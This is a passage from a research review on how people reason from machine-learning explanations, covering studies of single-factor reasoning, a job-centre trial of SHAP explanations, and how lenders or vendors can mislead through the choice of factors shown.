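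One student reasoned from width alone because it had always been a big factor, changing it until the output seemed likely to flip. Others repeated a change they had made before. Rawshan and colleagues estimate from the fitted models that people who had learned from trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials, and it was the least successful approach.

However, the task allowed people to change only one factor. Someone who wanted to reduce the debt and wait for a longer credit history could not give that answer. One student moved alcohol to its lowest value, found that this wasn't enough, and had no way to add a second change. The results show that people find it hard to choose a single effective change, but not how many factors they would have changed if they had been free to choose.

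The low success rates are also partly due to the explanations. The researchers counted a change as successful only if it flipped the real model's prediction. The explanations agreed with that model on 90% of the original cases, but their thresholds often differed from the model's, so a change that was just large enough according to the weights or the tree could easily be too small to flip the real prediction.

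### Taking the factors on show for the most important ones

People who use several factors can still misjudge which of them matter. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people in the UK what they could and couldn't conclude from explanations of models that used seven health measures to predict the risk of a chronic disease. Each person saw four explanations: a chart of each factor's overall importance, a map of how the output changed as two factors varied, a counterfactual that named two factors, and the model itself, as either an equation or a decision tree.

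For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be shown to be true or false from the explanation. For example, one counterfactual explanation was that a person with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 29 would have been at low risk. For the statement that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors, the right answer was "cannot infer", because a counterfactual doesn't rank the factors.

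Only 39% gave that answer, and the other three explanations did significantly worse. On average, people chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. According to Xuan and colleagues, readers tended to assume that the two factors in the counterfactual or on the map were the most important ones.

They did the same with the factor at the top of a decision tree. Suppose a lender's tree first splits applicants by whether their debt is above £15,000, but in both groups the lender refuses people with a short credit history and approves everyone else. Debt is at the top of the tree, but it never affects the decision. Real trees are rarely this extreme, and the top factor often matters a lot, but its position doesn't prove that it does.

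These mistakes are more reasonable than they look from the scores. Both "true" and "false" were wrong answers, so not everyone in the other 61% believed that BMI and glucose mattered most. The decision tree used only three of the seven factors, so any two that could flip its output were a good guess for the most influential. Some readers may also have thought that a complete tree is enough to work out which factor mattered most for a given person, which is a defensible view. Still, we would expect this pattern if people treat the selection of factors as a ranking.

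The importance chart led to a different error. Its bars showed how much each factor mattered but not in which direction, yet many readers accepted or rejected a statement that higher values would raise the predicted risk, which could not be judged from the chart. Participants in the *CoAX* study who added up unsigned scores also had to work out the directions themselves, but they could learn them from practice cases. Xuan and colleagues' participants had only the chart and whatever they already believed about health. Those who answered wrongly were more confident than those who noticed that the chart didn't give enough information. The same was true of the model itself, but the difference was not significant for the counterfactual or the map.

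### Planning around the biggest factor

Participants in these experiments had nothing at stake in the cases they judged. In interviews for Jin, Fan and colleagues' *EUCA* (2021), 32 members of the public in the Vancouver area imagined using AI to value their house, check their risk of diabetes, choose a self-driving car or study for an exam on birds. They then picked the types of explanation they would want from a set of cards. They all understood the bar charts of feature attributions and often chose them.

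Jin and colleagues concluded that some participants who wanted to improve an outcome were treating the attributions as causes or assuming that the factors were independent. One liked the chart because "you could target the biggest factors". Another saw that body weight had a longer bar than exercise and planned to change what she ate instead of going to the gym. A third would "just focus on blood sugar", because caloric intake seemed to add less risk. But these factors aren't independent, since exercise affects weight and food affects blood sugar.

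A participant looking at a different card, which plotted house price against size, noticed the same problem without help. The participant objected that a newer house half the size might sell for much more. People can therefore see that a single factor is not enough, at least on a subject they know well. The interviews can't show how common either reaction is, because Jin and colleagues do not count them and the scores on the cards were made up.

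How an explanation presents its factors could make the biggest one more dominant. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) describe two biases that can distort how people read explanations. The primacy effect can lead people to form an opinion from the first piece of information alone. Negativity bias can lead people, especially non-experts, to give bad news more weight than equally strong good news. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation of rule-based machine learning models* (2018) predicts that readers will favour the rules at the top of a list, and that this will do most harm when the order is arbitrary, for example when rules are listed in the order an algorithm found them.

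There is little evidence on whether the order of factors in an explanation affects how people use them. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced people's product ratings more when they came before other users' reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. This is an order effect for AI-written text, but a product summary is not a list of reasons. The *CoAX* study was not designed to detect either bias. Its examples listed the factors in a fixed order regardless of their scores, and neither "Type 1" nor "Type 2" was bad news. A letter to a refused applicant often puts the largest factor first and mentions only unfavourable ones, so both biases would lead the applicant to give more weight to debt than to income.

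### One factor or a few?

"Few-factor" describes how people predict a model's output better than "single-factor" does. Even those who relied on the highest unsigned scores seem to have used about two factors on average, and people shown signed scores used most of the five. Some individuals probably used only one, but no study here reports how many.

"Single-factor" describes people better when they decide what to change than when they predict, but the evidence for this is weaker: a few remarks in interviews, one student who always changed the width, and a task that allowed only single-factor answers. The difference would make sense, because a prediction can be right for several reasons, while a plan has to start with some factor, and the biggest is an obvious choice. It would also fit the evidence from Fernbach and colleagues that people who reason forward from one cause tend to neglect the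 others.

When people are asked which factors matter most, they seem to base their answer on how the explanation displays them. Readers in Xuan and colleagues' study picked two factors when the explanation showed two, and one when it was a tree with one factor at the top. A lender's letter that names only debt might therefore lead someone to use single-factor reasoning, even if that person would have added up all four scores had the lender sent them.

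All these numbers come from models with five to seven factors, whereas COMPAS uses more than 130. Rawshan and colleagues simulated people reasoning about up to nine factors. As the number of factors grew, accuracy fell without an explanation and rose with signed scores, but the researchers offer this only as a hypothesis to test on real people.

The online participants in the two studies by Rawshan and colleagues had also worked through practice cases that showed the right answers, and had passed comprehension tests that a third of recruits failed in one study and nearly half failed in the other. Refused applicants get neither the practice nor the tests. If the people who failed would have relied on fewer factors, the averages overstate how many factors an ordinary applicant would use.

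## Does a highlighted factor change people's beliefs and decisions?

People's answers about wines and mushrooms had no consequences, but counsellors in a European public employment service used a model's explanations while assessing people who had just lost their jobs. Their assessments seem to have got worse when the explanation included one particular factor, though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. Researchers have also found in laboratory experiments that an explanation can change what people believe about the world as well as about the model, and that naming a single factor sometimes helps.

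### Six job centres

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a model that suggested risk ratings to counsellors at an employment service. When someone registers there as unemployed, a counsellor has to rate their risk of long-term unemployment (a year or more out of work against their will) as low, medium or high. According to an earlier paper by Wan and colleagues on the same trial, the model used 95 factors, 89 about the person and six about the job centre.

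The trial ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at six job centres with 156 counsellors. All of them saw the model's rating and its risk score. The 79 counsellors at three of the centres also saw six factors picked out by SHAP, while the 77 at the other three did not. Counsellors could keep or replace the model's rating, and then stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed out of work.

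For a high rating, the six factors were those that had raised the person's risk the most. Factors that had lowered it were left out.

### Finding the factor in dispute

Wan and colleagues studied what happens when an explanation contradicts a counsellor's beliefs. They inferred those beliefs from records at the three centres without explanations, rather than asking counsellors directly. To do this, they used LASSO regression, which keeps only the most useful factors.

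In a regression predicting the model's ratings, a college education counted towards high risk, but its coefficient was only 0.127, compared with 1.163 for receiving a social integration subsidy. In a second regression, predicting counsellors' changes to those ratings, college education had the largest coefficient, 0.464 towards lowering the rating, and the next largest was 0.196. Counsellors apparently thought a degree made long-term unemployment less likely, the opposite of its effect on the model's ratings. Age was the only other factor listed in both regressions, and it was mostly associated with counsellors leaving the rating unchanged.

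This measures belief indirectly. Counsellors can lower a high rating but can't raise it, so any factor that raises the model's ratings will tend to go with downward changes, even if counsellors have no opinion about it. That can't easily explain the whole result, because the subsidy raised the model's ratings far more than a degree did and yet is missing from the second list. But the earlier paper lists the subsidy among the factors that led counsellors to lower ratings. By that list, two factors were in dispute, and the main result is about only one of them.

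### What happened to accuracy

The researchers analysed 5,728 cases in which the model gave a high rating. For the centres without explanations, they worked out whether college education would have been among the six factors, so they could compare similar cases. They also adjusted for the risk score and the time of year.

Accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower at the centres with explanations when college education was not among the six factors, and 13.9 points lower when it was. The gap of 10.4 points is the estimated effect of displaying the disputed factor, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 16 points. Adding up the coefficients in the same way gives the difference for ratings that counsellors kept and for those they overrode:

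| Difference in accuracy at centres with explanations | College not among the six factors | College among the six factors |
|---|---|---|
| All high ratings | −3.5 points | −13.9 points |
| Counsellor kept the rating | −2.4 points | −7.3 points |
| Counsellor overrode the rating | +2.3 points | −19.2 points |

For ratings that counsellors kept, the additional drop of 4.9 points could have been due to chance. Most of the overall drop came from ratings they overrode. A counsellor who overrides a high rating is predicting that the person will find work within a year. An explanation on the counsellor's screen can hardly change whether that happens, so if the explanation caused the drop, it did so by leading counsellors to override the wrong cases.

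Counsellors may have known something useful about graduates. At centres without explanations, the ratings they overrode were 43 points less accurate than the ones they kept in most cases, but only 16 points less accurate in cases where college education would have been listed in the explanation. At centres that showed the explanation, the gap in those cases was about 27 points.

### Causal overattribution

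Wan and colleagues attribute the drop to "causal overattribution", giving one factor too much credit for an outcome. On their account, a factor that contradicts a counsellor's belief attracts attention, as did the speaker whom observers faced in Taylor and Fiske's seating experiment. The counsellor then pays less attention to other factors that should have counted, and dealing with the contradiction also takes mental effort.

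A loan officer could make the same mistake with the refused applicant. Suppose the officer thinks recent credit applications are harmless, sees them listed as a reason for refusal, and approves the loan. Even if the officer is right about them, setting that factor to its average only raises the approval score from 15% to 27%, because the debt and the short credit history are still enough for a refusal.

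The results fit this account, but nobody measured what the counsellors paid attention to. A counsellor who saw a degree listed as a risk might have decided that the model was unreliable and ignored its rating, which could produce the same overrides. Displaying college education lowered counsellors' confidence by about 0.16 points when they overrode the rating and raised it by 0.17 when they kept it, which only partly fits Wan and colleagues' other suggestion, that a prominent factor can make people overconfident. The trial's records might help show whether the degree drew attention away from other factors. If it did, those factors should have had less influence on overrides when the degree was displayed.

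The earlier paper estimated how many factors influenced the ratings. A regression for an individual counsellor's final ratings kept 62 terms, compared with 145 for the model's ratings. The 62 terms are only weak evidence that the counsellor considered more than one factor, because when a counsellor keeps the model's rating, the final rating also reflects the factors behind the model's.

The small number of centres is a more serious problem. For technical reasons, the researchers assigned whole centres, not individual counsellors, to receive explanations. Three centres out of six can be chosen in only 20 ways. Even if the actual choice gave the largest drop of all 20, there would be a 5% chance of that happening if explanations had no effect. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for the main result but reports no adjustment for similarity between cases from the same centre.

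A bad local job market for graduates would not explain the pattern well. It would have made counsellors' overrides less accurate and the ratings they kept more accurate, but the ratings they kept also became slightly less accurate. However, counsellors at the three centres with explanations might have been worse at judging graduates. The two groups of counsellors were similar in age, education, gender and length of service, but differed in how many people they saw each month (p = 0.04).

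Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, found that across the whole trial, explanations had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions and slightly increased confidence. This is compatible with the 10-point drop, which applies only to high ratings with one factor on display. But when the average effect is close to zero, a large effect in one subgroup needs to be replicated, preferably with another disputed factor and many more centres.

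In the earlier paper, counsellors were more confident when the explanation listed factors that usually drove their own ratings. Their confidence was 0.28 points higher on the five-point scale when at least four such factors appeared than when none did. A counsellor might therefore favour one of two people with equal risk scores just because the reasons given for that person's score look more familiar.

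### Beliefs about the world

The counsellors already had views about graduates, but people can also form new beliefs from an explanation. Researchers as well as beginners can mistake a model's factors for causes in the world. Sarpong and Commey list claims from published papers, such as that one factor matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a claim without further assumptions about what causes what.

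Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, ran experiments in which 607 laypeople played investment games and 153 property experts estimated the asking prices of German flats. Some participants had no help, some saw an AI system's predictions, and some saw predictions with a score for each factor's contribution. The scores changed how people weighed the information and what they believed about the factors, and also affected their decisions in related areas. People more readily accepted what fitted their existing beliefs, so misconceptions could survive or even grow.

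Counterfactuals can also change such beliefs, as in Tešić and Hahn's experiments on salary advice. For each of nine factors, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to their friend Tom as a way to raise his salary. The two ratings can reasonably differ, since people who rent penthouses probably earn more, but renting one wouldn't raise Tom's salary.

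In the first experiment, 31 people saw only an AI system's prediction for Tom, and their advice did not differ significantly from that of the 30 who heard nothing about AI (p = 0.74). The 32 who also read counterfactuals made stronger recommendations (p < 0.001). The counterfactuals had no clear effect for an advanced degree or the choice between public and private sector, which people already recommended. The effect came from the other seven factors, which included expensive haircuts and a smart watch.

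The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation in recommendations. That figure matches what the test would give if all 837 ratings had come from different people, which suggests the analysis did not account for the fact that 93 people gave nine ratings each. Ratings from the same person tend to be alike, so the p-values are probably too low.

The second experiment adds support because it repeated the result with 271 new people, although it used the same kind of test. Three of its six groups, each with 44 to 46 people, had the same conditions as before. The other three had those conditions plus a note warning that correlations need not be causes. For people who saw counterfactuals, the note also stated that the explanations described only correlations. The note appeared on its own page, with a reminder before the questions.

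Without the note, counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations than the prediction alone. With the note, people who saw counterfactuals made weaker recommendations (p = 0.01), about as strong as those of people who saw only the prediction. But they still recommended the changes more strongly than people who had heard nothing about AI (p ≤ 0.002), according to the appendix to Tešić and Hahn's preprint. In this experiment the prediction alone had also strengthened recommendations, and the note did not significantly reduce that effect. The note therefore removed what the counterfactuals had added, but not the influence of learning that an AI system used these factors.

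The whole session took less than nine minutes on average, so it's unclear whether the correction would last until someone had to act on it. For example, a refused applicant might remember the sentence about income but forget a warning printed beneath it.

### When naming one factor helps

Explanations that name a single factor can also improve people's understanding. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the decisions of an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five factors: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender and whether the person's stomach was full.

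Participants practised on 40 cases with feedback and then predicted 40 more without it. During practice, one group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The third group saw only the decision. Across both phases, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with no explanation. Only the counterfactual group did significantly better than the group without explanations, by about four correct answers in 80.

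The design gave single-factor explanations a good chance of working. The researchers chose cases in which changing only the named factor would have reversed the decision, so that factor was always necessary. Each of the five factors was named in eight practice cases, so an attentive participant would have learned something about all five. A refused applicant, by contrast, usually gets one letter about one decision.

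Four later experiments used the same app to compare counterfactual and causal explanations. None included a group that got no explanation, so they can show which wording helps more, but not whether naming a factor is better than naming none. In the first, 177 people found counterfactuals more helpful but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. In the second, 173 people imagined that the cases described themselves and decided whether they would be prepared to drive. Their decisions matched the app's more often overall after counterfactuals, but counterfactuals did better on only eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did better on six. People seemed to learn most from whichever wording mentioned being over the limit.

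Prior knowledge made more difference than wording. Some participants in each experiment saw the same cases with the factors relabelled as properties of chemicals, and judged whether the chemicals were safe to handle. In the first two experiments, these participants agreed with the app 56–57% of the time, compared with 63–66% for those who judged the drinking cases.

In the other two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the app always gave a wrong decision and a wrong explanation, such as that drinking less would have put someone over the limit. In the drinking cases, people agreed with it only 42–43% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. For the chemicals, which they knew little about, they agreed 52–53% of the time.

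People who knew about alcohol were right to reject an explanation that contradicted their knowledge. The job counsellors may have reacted to the degree in a similar way, but their overrides became less accurate. Wan and colleagues accept that such conflicts could improve decisions when people have information the model lacks, and that an organisation can't tell in advance whether decisions will get better or worse.

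### Would showing more factors change the result?

Tešić and Hahn used counterfactuals that each named one factor. They suggest that a counterfactual naming several factors might change people's causal beliefs less, but they didn't test this. The employment service always displayed six factors, so its trial can't show whether counsellors would have coped better with three or twelve.

Few decision experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to vary the number of factors, and most vary the kind of explanation or its presentation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) presented the same importance scores as highlighting, a bar chart or text. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) is closer to the loan example, but its explanation gave a SHAP score for every attribute of a loan request. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and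 Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied the style of written explanations. In that study, people followed the AI system more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, but they were no more accurate.

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people chose between their own estimate of a house price and an AI system's. Importance scores and ordinary counterfactuals did not significantly change how often they chose the AI system's estimate, but counterfactuals that gave a range of values made them choose it more often. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house, as they did in half of these trials, no type of explanation had a significant effect. Hiding facts changed how much people knew about the house, not how many factors the explanation named.

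*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, an older series of experiments, tested 3,800 people on models that behaved identically but differed in how many factors they used and whether people could see how they worked. People who could see inside a model with few factors were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Those who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

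That result counts against simply giving people more detail, but it doesn't show what happens when a lender discloses only one of the four factors its model uses. To find out, researchers could show several groups the same decision from the same model, vary how many of the model's factors each group sees, and ask everyone about the factors they didn't see.

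## Can people be misled by a choice of which factors to show?

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) ran a similar experiment but varied which factors people saw. Everyone judged the same model, which used race and gender to help decide who should get bail. Hardly anyone who saw the model itself would have trusted it, but most people who saw an explanation that left out race and gender would have.

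The paper defines a misleading explanation by its effect. Let O(E) be 1 if a person trusts the model after seeing explanation E, and 0 if not. Let O*(B) be 1 if the model, B, deserves trust, and 0 if not. E is misleading when O(E) ≠ O*(B). The researchers showed people the model itself to find out whether it deserved trust. An explanation that makes people distrust a sound model is misleading under this definition. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an explanation chosen in good faith can also be misleading.

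### A bail model that used race and gender

After an arrest in the US, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for the trial. The researchers had records of about 32,000 defendants who had been out on bail, with 37 factors for each and a label for whether the person had fled or committed another crime. They asked 47 law students which of these factors a model should use or leave out. Race and gender were the clearest ones to leave out. The students most wanted a model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

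The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two factors students most wanted. The model was a list of if-then rules, so people could read it. One rule rated Black men who didn't pay rent as risky. On new cases, the model was right 83% of the time.

They also built three explanations, each a list of rules fitted to the model's outputs. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, chosen at random. Based on what they saw, the students answered yes or no to whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

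| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Of the three explanations, the one with the highest fidelity produced the least trust, so differences in fidelity can't account for the result. The reasons students wrote down mainly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

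### Why fidelity gives no protection

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way. For example, a model might use a forbidden factor, x₂, and output 1 whenever x₂ is zero or more. If an innocent factor, x₁, always has the same value as x₂, then an explanation that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is zero or more will match the model on every case. Its fidelity is 100%, yet it shows a factor that the model never uses. Testing more cases from the same population won't expose the mismatch, because the two factors don't differ in any of them.

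Real factors rarely agree perfectly, so the paper also gives a looser result. It rests on the fact that if one set of rules disagrees with a second on 1% of cases, and the second disagrees with a third on 2%, the first and third can disagree on at most 3%. Applied to an explanation that leaves out the forbidden factors, this gives:

disagreement with the model ≤ L + 2R + A

L is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. R is how often the best substitute model that doesn't use the forbidden factors disagrees with the original. A is the extra disagreement from keeping the forbidden factors out when explaining the substitute. If L and R are each 1% and A is 0.5%, the innocent-looking explanation disagrees with the model on at most 3.5% of cases, so its fidelity is at least 96.5%. R is small whenever the permitted factors together predict the forbidden one, as correlated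 factors often do.

Fidelity can also be high because one output is common. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time, because 5.2% of candidates failed. The model does 1.1 points worse, so the Black men who passed must outnumber those who failed by 1.1% of all candidates. At most 5.2% of candidates were Black men who failed, so at most 6.3% were Black men who passed, and Black men made up at most 11.5% of candidates. The rule "everyone passes" therefore matches the model on at least 88% of cases, although it uses no factors.

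Model owners can also design a model so that standard tools such as LIME and SHAP report a harmless factor, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). A recent survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), counts this weakness among the most significant findings in its field.

### A legal veto or a causal mistake?

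The bail experiment seems, from its reported percentages, to have had only about ten students per group, with 1 of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9 trusting the model. Those groups account for 40 of the 41 students. On these counts, 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender trusted the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who didn't. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. But 8 of 9 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 52% to nearly 100%, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. So there is good evidence that leaving out race and gender raised trust, and almost none that adding the expected factors raised it further.

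The researchers had assumed that people trust a model only if its explanation includes the factors they want and omits the ones they object to. The 70% result doesn't fit that assumption, because the explanation omitted all four factors. Most of these students apparently trusted the model as long as its explanation showed nothing they objected to.

A student who rejected the model because it used race was relying on one factor, but that needn't be a mistake. US law forbids many decisions based on race, and someone applying such a rule doesn't need to weigh race against a defendant's criminal record. Under that rule, the use of race is enough reason not to deploy the model, even if it rarely changes a rating. This is single-factor reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the student thought race was the main cause of the ratings.

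The students who trusted the model made a different mistake. They treated a list of rules as complete, like the loan applicant who assumes that an unmentioned credit history did no harm. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal. A careful reader could have worked out that the model might use race while the explanation used a stand-in for it. But most people would probably take the warning to be about the factors they could see, since it doesn't mention any others. Every group received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

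Other parts of the design may have raised the numbers. The researchers told students that the explanation came from "state-of-the-art ML", asked them to judge the model by it, and let them answer only yes or no. Some might have chosen "can't tell" if it had been an option, although most people in Xuan and colleagues' study overlooked that answer when it was available. The students had also earlier identified race and gender as factors to avoid, which may have prompted them to check only for those two. When six other students from the same pool could question the model in several ways, only one trusted it.

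An experiment to separate a legal veto from a causal mistake would need a second suspicious factor that no law forbids, such as the day of the week of the arrest. Researchers could tell one group that the model uses race and another that it uses the day of arrest. In both groups, changing the factor would change only 1 rating in 100, and participants would see enough examples to work this out. They would then say whether they would deploy the model and estimate how many ratings depend on the factor. People applying a legal veto should reject the model that uses race, even though they accurately estimate that few ratings depend on it, and should mostly accept the model that uses the day of arrest. People who oversimplify causes should greatly overestimate the effect of either factor, and those with higher estimates should reject the model more often.

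Another group would see an explanation that omits race and say whether the model uses race, doesn't use it, or might use it. If most say it doesn't, they have wrongly assumed that the explanation lists every factor. If most say it might but would still deploy the model, they trust it for some other reason.

The comparison factor would need testing in advance, because people object to the use of far more factors than the law forbids. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), a majority of respondents judged half of the factors behind COMPAS unfair to use for predicting crime, although none of them was race or gender. Some of those factors, such as education and behaviour at school, divided opinion. If participants rejected the use of the day of arrest on moral grounds, the result would look the same as a rejection on legal grounds.

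### Later experiments

No direct replication of the bail study seems to have appeared by December 2026, but several later experiments test parts of it.

In the closest study, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, which the model used in its predictions. The rest saw each applicant's university instead, and the model rated applicants from women's colleges lower. Each round had five male and five female applicants, and the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each factor had influenced the prediction.

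People who saw a chart that included gender rated the model as less fair than people who saw no chart, but a chart that showed the university instead made no significant difference. Unlike the bail explanations, both charts were faithful, so people can miss discrimination even when the explanation shows the factor the model used, if they don't know what that factor stands for. They recognised the bias more often once the researchers told them which universities were associated with women.

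But when people made decisions about applicants, they predicted on-time repayment for fewer women with either chart than without one. Those who saw gender on the chart had noticed the unfairness and still moved closer to the model's ratings. This counts against a simple veto, though a person can object to a model in general and still follow it for a particular applicant. The law students, by contrast, had to decide only whether to deploy the model. Some participants in the university version adopted the factor as their own reason, including one who wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

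*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) gives more support to the veto. Across eleven surveys, 818 people judged a model that recommended loans using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The original version approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The researchers also trained a fairer version, with similar approval rates for men and women and for older and younger people. People trusted it more, but some still called it discriminatory because sex and age were among its factors. One survey question may have encouraged this, because it asked whether the model "includes potentially discriminating factors", and a person could say yes just because sex was on the list.

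In another of their comparisons, the model and its factors stayed the same and only the display changed. One group saw a plain chart, and the other could also open graphs of how the output varied with each factor. The group with the extra graphs saw slightly less bias and trusted the model slightly more. The difference in trust was 0.2 standard deviations, so a random person from that group would trust the model more than a random person from the other about 56% of the time. How people expected to fare mattered far more, with trust 1.26 standard deviations higher when they thought the model would lend to them, or agreed that it shouldn't.

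The bar exam study by Correll and colleagues is the hardest to explain by single-factor reasoning. Its 83 participants each judged eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's details, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. The third group saw all of this, plus charts showing where the candidate stood on every factor and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real results. The information was accurate, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

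The third group agreed with the model on 83% of candidates, compared with 70% for the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group that saw the least. In that group, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the whole rule.

These people saw many factors, and seeing more of them increased their trust. Many seem to have assumed that the model used everything on the screen, including grades and class rank, so the two factors it really used looked like two among many. People can therefore be misled even when the important factor is shown and they don't focus on just one. The study doesn't show which addition misled the third group, because that group received several at once. Ratings of racial fairness differed between the groups, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias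 and ethics did not differ significantly.

### Who gains from choosing the factors?

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial contexts for explanations. Engineers debugging their own company's model are in a cooperative context, because they want to know what it really does. The context is adversarial when a bank has refused a customer who suspects discrimination, since anything true the bank reveals could help the customer contest the decision.

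They also explain why people might trust an explanation too much in the adversarial case. We learn to trust a human expert's reasons over many dealings, in which we can check them and trust the expert less after a bad explanation. A refused applicant gets one letter, can't test it, and may never deal with the lender again, so the lender loses little if the letter is unhelpful.

A lender may have several motives for choosing which factors to show. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes a bank that hides its preference for one group by telling a refused applicant that doubling their income would have got them the loan, when belonging to that group would also have been enough. The bank could also discourage applicants it doesn't want by telling them about nearly impossible changes, while telling favoured applicants about small ones, such as borrowing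 slightly less.

In the running example, a much lower debt or a much higher income would have been enough for approval, so the lender could truthfully mention either. A lender that sells debt consolidation loans might mention the debt. A lender that doesn't want the applicant to reapply might mention the income, since the applicant would need a pay rise of nearly half.

Vendors want customers to adopt their models, so they benefit from showing buyers only the factors those buyers approve of. The law students faced a very similar situation. After an accident, the maker of a self-driving car has a reason to choose an explanation that blames the road or another driver. A firm facing an audit wants to keep sensitive factors out of the explanation. Goethals and colleagues add the example of a recruitment site that tells a rejected candidate to learn the programming language Python and shows an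 advertisement for a Python course beside that advice.

Their political example depends most directly on readers' causal mistakes. Someone who favours strict immigration rules has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. They publicise the importance of language skills and employment, and leave out government support and community involvement. Each published statement about the model could be true, but the public would still be misled if they thought the few factors they were shown were the main causes of integration and supported stricter rules.

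These cases are all hypothetical. US lenders' duty to give accurate reasons limits which factors they can show, but they still have some choice when a decision has several true explanations. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations which highlight a few factors give decision-makers "unchecked power".

Choosing which factors to show can also serve better ends. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness in simulated parole decisions. Participants who saw these explanations along with a model's recommendations showed less bias on most measures than people who decided without AI, though the recommendations may account for some of that difference. Goethals and colleagues also imagine a provider who avoids explanations that would reinforce stereotypes, but they doubt that a company should make this choice without oversight.

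### Many true explanations to choose from

Providers can choose which factors to show because respectable explanation methods often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they came across conflicting explanations in their everyday work, and they had no principled way to decide between them. Much of the choice is therefore probably made out of habit or convenience. A reader who takes the factors shown as the whole reason is just as misled when the provider means well.

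Goethals and colleagues show how much explanations can differ for one person refused credit in an Australian dataset with 14 factors. One counterfactual method changed only whether the person had a bank account. Another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 factors, including sex. Each method's changes would have reversed the model's decision. An applicant given either of the single-factor explanations could easily take that factor for the reason they were refused.

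This case is not unusual. Bordt and colleagues found that a typical complex model of a German credit dataset with 20 factors had more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. They argue that such models have no unique "true internal reason" for a decision, so a better method couldn't uncover one. Tests can rule out explanation methods that ignore the model, but they can't show which of the remaining methods is correct. If that is right, a provider can mislead people without making a false statement about the model.

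Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, asked whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking. They define it as reporting a counterfactual that doesn't rank first under the provider's own stated rule. In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model would have approved a man who earned €28,000, with everything else the same. It would also have approved a woman aged 31 who earned €26,000 in a permanent job. If the lender's rule is to change as few factors as possible, the counterfactual about gender ranks first, because it changes two factors and the other changes three. If the rule is to keep the total change small after putting the factors on a common scale, the other ranks first, with a total of 1.025 against 1.044. Both rules are reasonable, and an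 auditor told only the second would find nothing wrong with an explanation that left out gender.

Cherry-picking can stay hidden even when the provider shares its code and states a rule for choosing explanations. In a test on US census data, Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that involved sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor would have found no discrepancies after checking the first ten people, but eight after checking 100.

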